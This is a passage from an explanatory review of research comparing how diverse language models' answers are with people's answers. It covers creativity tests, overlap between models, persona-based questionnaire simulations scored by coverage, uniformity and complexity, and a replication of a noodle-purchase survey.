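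Wenger and Kenett also tested whether the form of the answers caused the gap. With their first prompt for alternative uses, models wrote longer answers than people did. Rewording the prompt brought the lengths closer together but raised the distance between models only from 0.427 to 0.459. But when they kept only one-word answers, the gap between people and models fell from 0.279 to 0.142. They describe the effect of form as small, but this drop suggests that form could account for up to half of the gap. The exact share is uncertain because one-word answers may also differ from longer ones in content.

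Changing the instructions helped less than one might expect. A system prompt that demanded bold answers and offered $200 for the highest score raised the distance between models to 0.576. An instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492.

The human baseline seems sound. Crowd workers might have used chatbots to answer, so Wenger and Kenett checked their results against tests that other researchers had given in person before chatbots were common. The older answers were somewhat more varied on the alternative uses test and less varied on the other two.

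The evidence on models is weaker, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The published significance tests treat all distances as independent, so they overstate how certain the result is for models in general. All seven models also received the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", while the people shared no comparable context. The study therefore measures how much models differ in a shared default context, and varying the context for each model might have reduced the gap between models and people.

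### Why pooling models may add little

Jiang and colleagues also compared answers between models, using the same 100 open-ended queries as in their study of repetition within each model. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model were the most similar pair, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they have the same developer.

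The 50 most similar answers to each query, out of the 1,250 that all 25 models produced, came from about eight different models on average. They would come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore overlap considerably but are far from identical.

Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to these queries, so the similarities can't show how much less diverse the models' answers are than people's. The study also doesn't establish why the answers are similar. Developers may use similar training data or train on text that other models generated, and post-training may favor the same style.

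Overlap between models limits what a user gains by combining them. The earlier entropy identity also applies with models in place of contexts, so pooling increases diversity only to the extent that one can tell from an answer which model wrote it. Suppose half the answers come from the invented model in earlier sections, which uses a river metaphor 80% of the time and three rarer metaphors otherwise. The diversity of the pool then depends on which model supplies the other half.

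| Second model | River's share of the pool | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Same metaphors with the same shares | 80% | 2.05 |
| 80% rivers, three different rare metaphors | 80% | 2.36 |
| Four entirely different metaphors, shares 80%, 8%, 6%, 6% | 40% | 4.10 |

The middle case has seven metaphors instead of four, but the effective number barely rises because both models use the river most often. Adding more models like these would not reduce the river's share. Pooling the models would still help a user who wants rare metaphors, but a user who reads only two or three answers would hardly notice a difference.

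### Giving one model many profiles

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, came closer to a matched comparison by giving each model many different contexts. They wrote 1,144 profiles of people with 26 attributes, including age, occupation, politics, hobbies and personality. Eight models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each of these people, rating every statement from 1 to 5. The human comparison group was 2,058 Americans who had completed the same questionnaire.

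Each set of 44 ratings is a point in a 44-dimensional space, and the researchers used three measures to compare the shapes of the two populations. *Coverage* measures how much of the human region the model reaches. Around each human point $x_j$, the researchers draw a sphere that extends to the $k$-th nearest other human, at distance $r_k(x_j)$. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one of the model's points, $X_g$:

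$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{dist}(x_j, X_g) \le r_k(x_j)\right]$$

*Uniformity* measures whether the points form clusters. Let $u_t$ be the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest persona, and $w_t$ the distance from a randomly chosen persona to its nearest neighbor:

$$H = \frac{\sum_t u_t}{\sum_t u_t + \sum_t w_t}$$

Randomly scattered personas score about 0.5. If the personas form tight clusters, each has close neighbors while most random points are far from any persona, so the score approaches 1.

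*Complexity* estimates in how many independent directions the answers vary around each point. With $r_\ell$ as the distance to the $\ell$-th nearest neighbor, it is

$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Points along a line score about 1, and points spread over a flat surface score about 2. This measure is needed because a single line winding through the human region can have high coverage. The table shows results for people and five models.

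| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (0.5 = random) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Answers from seven of the eight models clustered more than people's answers did. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, gave varied answers, but most of them fell outside the region of human answers. Judged by its complexity score alone, it would have looked like the most diverse model.

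The human coverage of 1.00 comes from comparing the human sample with itself, so it is not a realistic target. With $k = 5$, for example, a new random sample of 1,144 people from the same population would cover only about 89% of the spheres.

Increasing the number of profiles from 50 to 1,100 didn't close the gap. Coverage and complexity rose only slowly, and clustering became stronger. All the profiles came from the same pool, so the test doesn't show whether more detailed profiles would help.

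### Could thin profiles explain the clusters?

Most of the 26 attributes in each profile are of little use for predicting how someone would answer a personality questionnaire. The profiles rate each of the five main personality traits only as low, neutral or high, which allows 243 combinations. A model that follows these labels closely will produce clusters, whereas real people differ by degrees and in how they read each statement. Consistent with this explanation, the models that followed the labels best also exaggerated the gap between high and low personas. In Qwen3-32B, this gap averaged 13.7 standard deviations, compared with the 2 that psychologists already call huge.

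People who share a profile also differ in ways the profile leaves out. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured the variance in human answers that remained after accounting for the persona, and compared it with the variance in GPT-5-mini's repeated answers when given the same persona. The model's variance was about 12% of the remaining human variance, ranging from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders. Repeated sampling therefore doesn't replace the missing personal details. Some of the remaining human variance may come from individuals answering inconsistently, and the comparison doesn't separate this from differences between people.

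Thin profiles alone don't determine how varied a model's answers are. All eight models received the same profiles, but their coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training for role-play, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers, even though the profiles specified high and low traits. But on 131 moral dilemmas, it used the widest range of ratings of any model tested.

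Models also leave out some of the information in their persona profiles. When they introduced themselves in character, they mentioned gender in 89% of texts and country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%, though a model may express an attribute without naming it. The models wrote three introductions for each persona, which made it possible to separate the effect of the profile from that of sampling. Profiles accounted for 51% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's writing style but only 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her's. MiniMax's introductions were the most complex, but most of their variety came from resampling.

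The comparison with people is also uncertain because the profiles describe people from several countries, while the reference group is American. Xiao and colleagues argue that a global sample would widen the gap. But an accurate simulation of people elsewhere might also miss parts of the region that the American respondents occupy, which would lower its coverage. For a separate chart, they gave Qwen3-32B profiles of the 2,058 human respondents and still found clusters. This makes a mismatch between populations a less likely explanation, though charts that compress 44 dimensions into two can exaggerate clusters.

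A stronger test would be to have people answer the questionnaire in the role of each profile. If their answers formed the same clusters, the profiles would be causing the clustering. If the answers were more spread out, the difference would come from how models use the profiles.

### Replicating a survey one respondent at a time

Matching the model's contexts to actual respondents removes some of this uncertainty. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replicated an unpublished Korean survey from 2010 in which 52 people in their twenties shopped for instant noodles under 12 promotions. Ten models received each person's profile, which included their weekly noodle consumption, along with their preferences among the three brands. The models predicted whether each person would buy anything, which brand they would choose and how many packs.

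The researchers compared the full distributions of answers as well as the averages. As a baseline, they pooled the human answers from all 12 promotions and used the pooled distribution as the prediction for every promotion. The table shows each result's distance from the human answers, where zero is a perfect match.

| Answer | Best model | Pooled human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy | 0.003 | 0.001 |
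| Brand | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| Number of packs | 1.467 | 0.641 |

(The first two rows use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The last gives the average number of packs by which answers would have to change for the distributions to match.)

Half of the models beat the baseline on brand choice, perhaps because the prompt stated each person's brand preferences. No model beat it on the number of packs, even though the profiles included weekly consumption. The models' answers were too concentrated. Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate average number of packs, but three other models matched the full distribution better, so comparing only the averages would have been misleading.

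The baseline is hard to beat because it uses the human answers, and the promotions changed those answers only modestly. Still, the results suggest that relevant personal details don't always restore human variation. Averaged over models and questions, giving the same facts as structured data instead of prose reduced the distance from 0.283 to 0.237, and asking for structured reasoning before the answer increased it from 0.264 to 0.290.

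### What a gap means

A difference between a model's answers and people's is evidence about the model when both had the same relevant information. The comparison of essay comments comes close to this standard, and it suggests that the models favor mechanical fixes more than teachers do. The car comparison doesn't meet it, because GPT-4o gave its five identical recommendations in one context, as a single adviser might, while the human answers came from eight people with different preferences.

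A gap measured with standard prompts is also weak evidence of how much variety there is in the work of people who use models. Wenger and Kenett warn that users could converge on similar ideas whichever model they choose. But users write different requests, continue different conversations, and select and edit what they receive. This could restore some variety, though their work could still end up similar.

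Experiments with users can directly test whether a model makes people's writing more alike. Wenger and Kenett describe one by Doshi and Hauser in which writers helped by GPT-4 produced stories that were individually more creative but more alike than those of unaided writers. This is better evidence about a population of users than any comparison of models alone, though it covers only one model and one kind of writing.

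A model and people can get different diversity scores even when their ideas are equally varied. This can happen if people write two words and the model writes twenty, or if the researchers remove duplicates from only one set of answers. A gap can also arise by chance, and comparing two random halves of the human answers shows how large such a gap can be.
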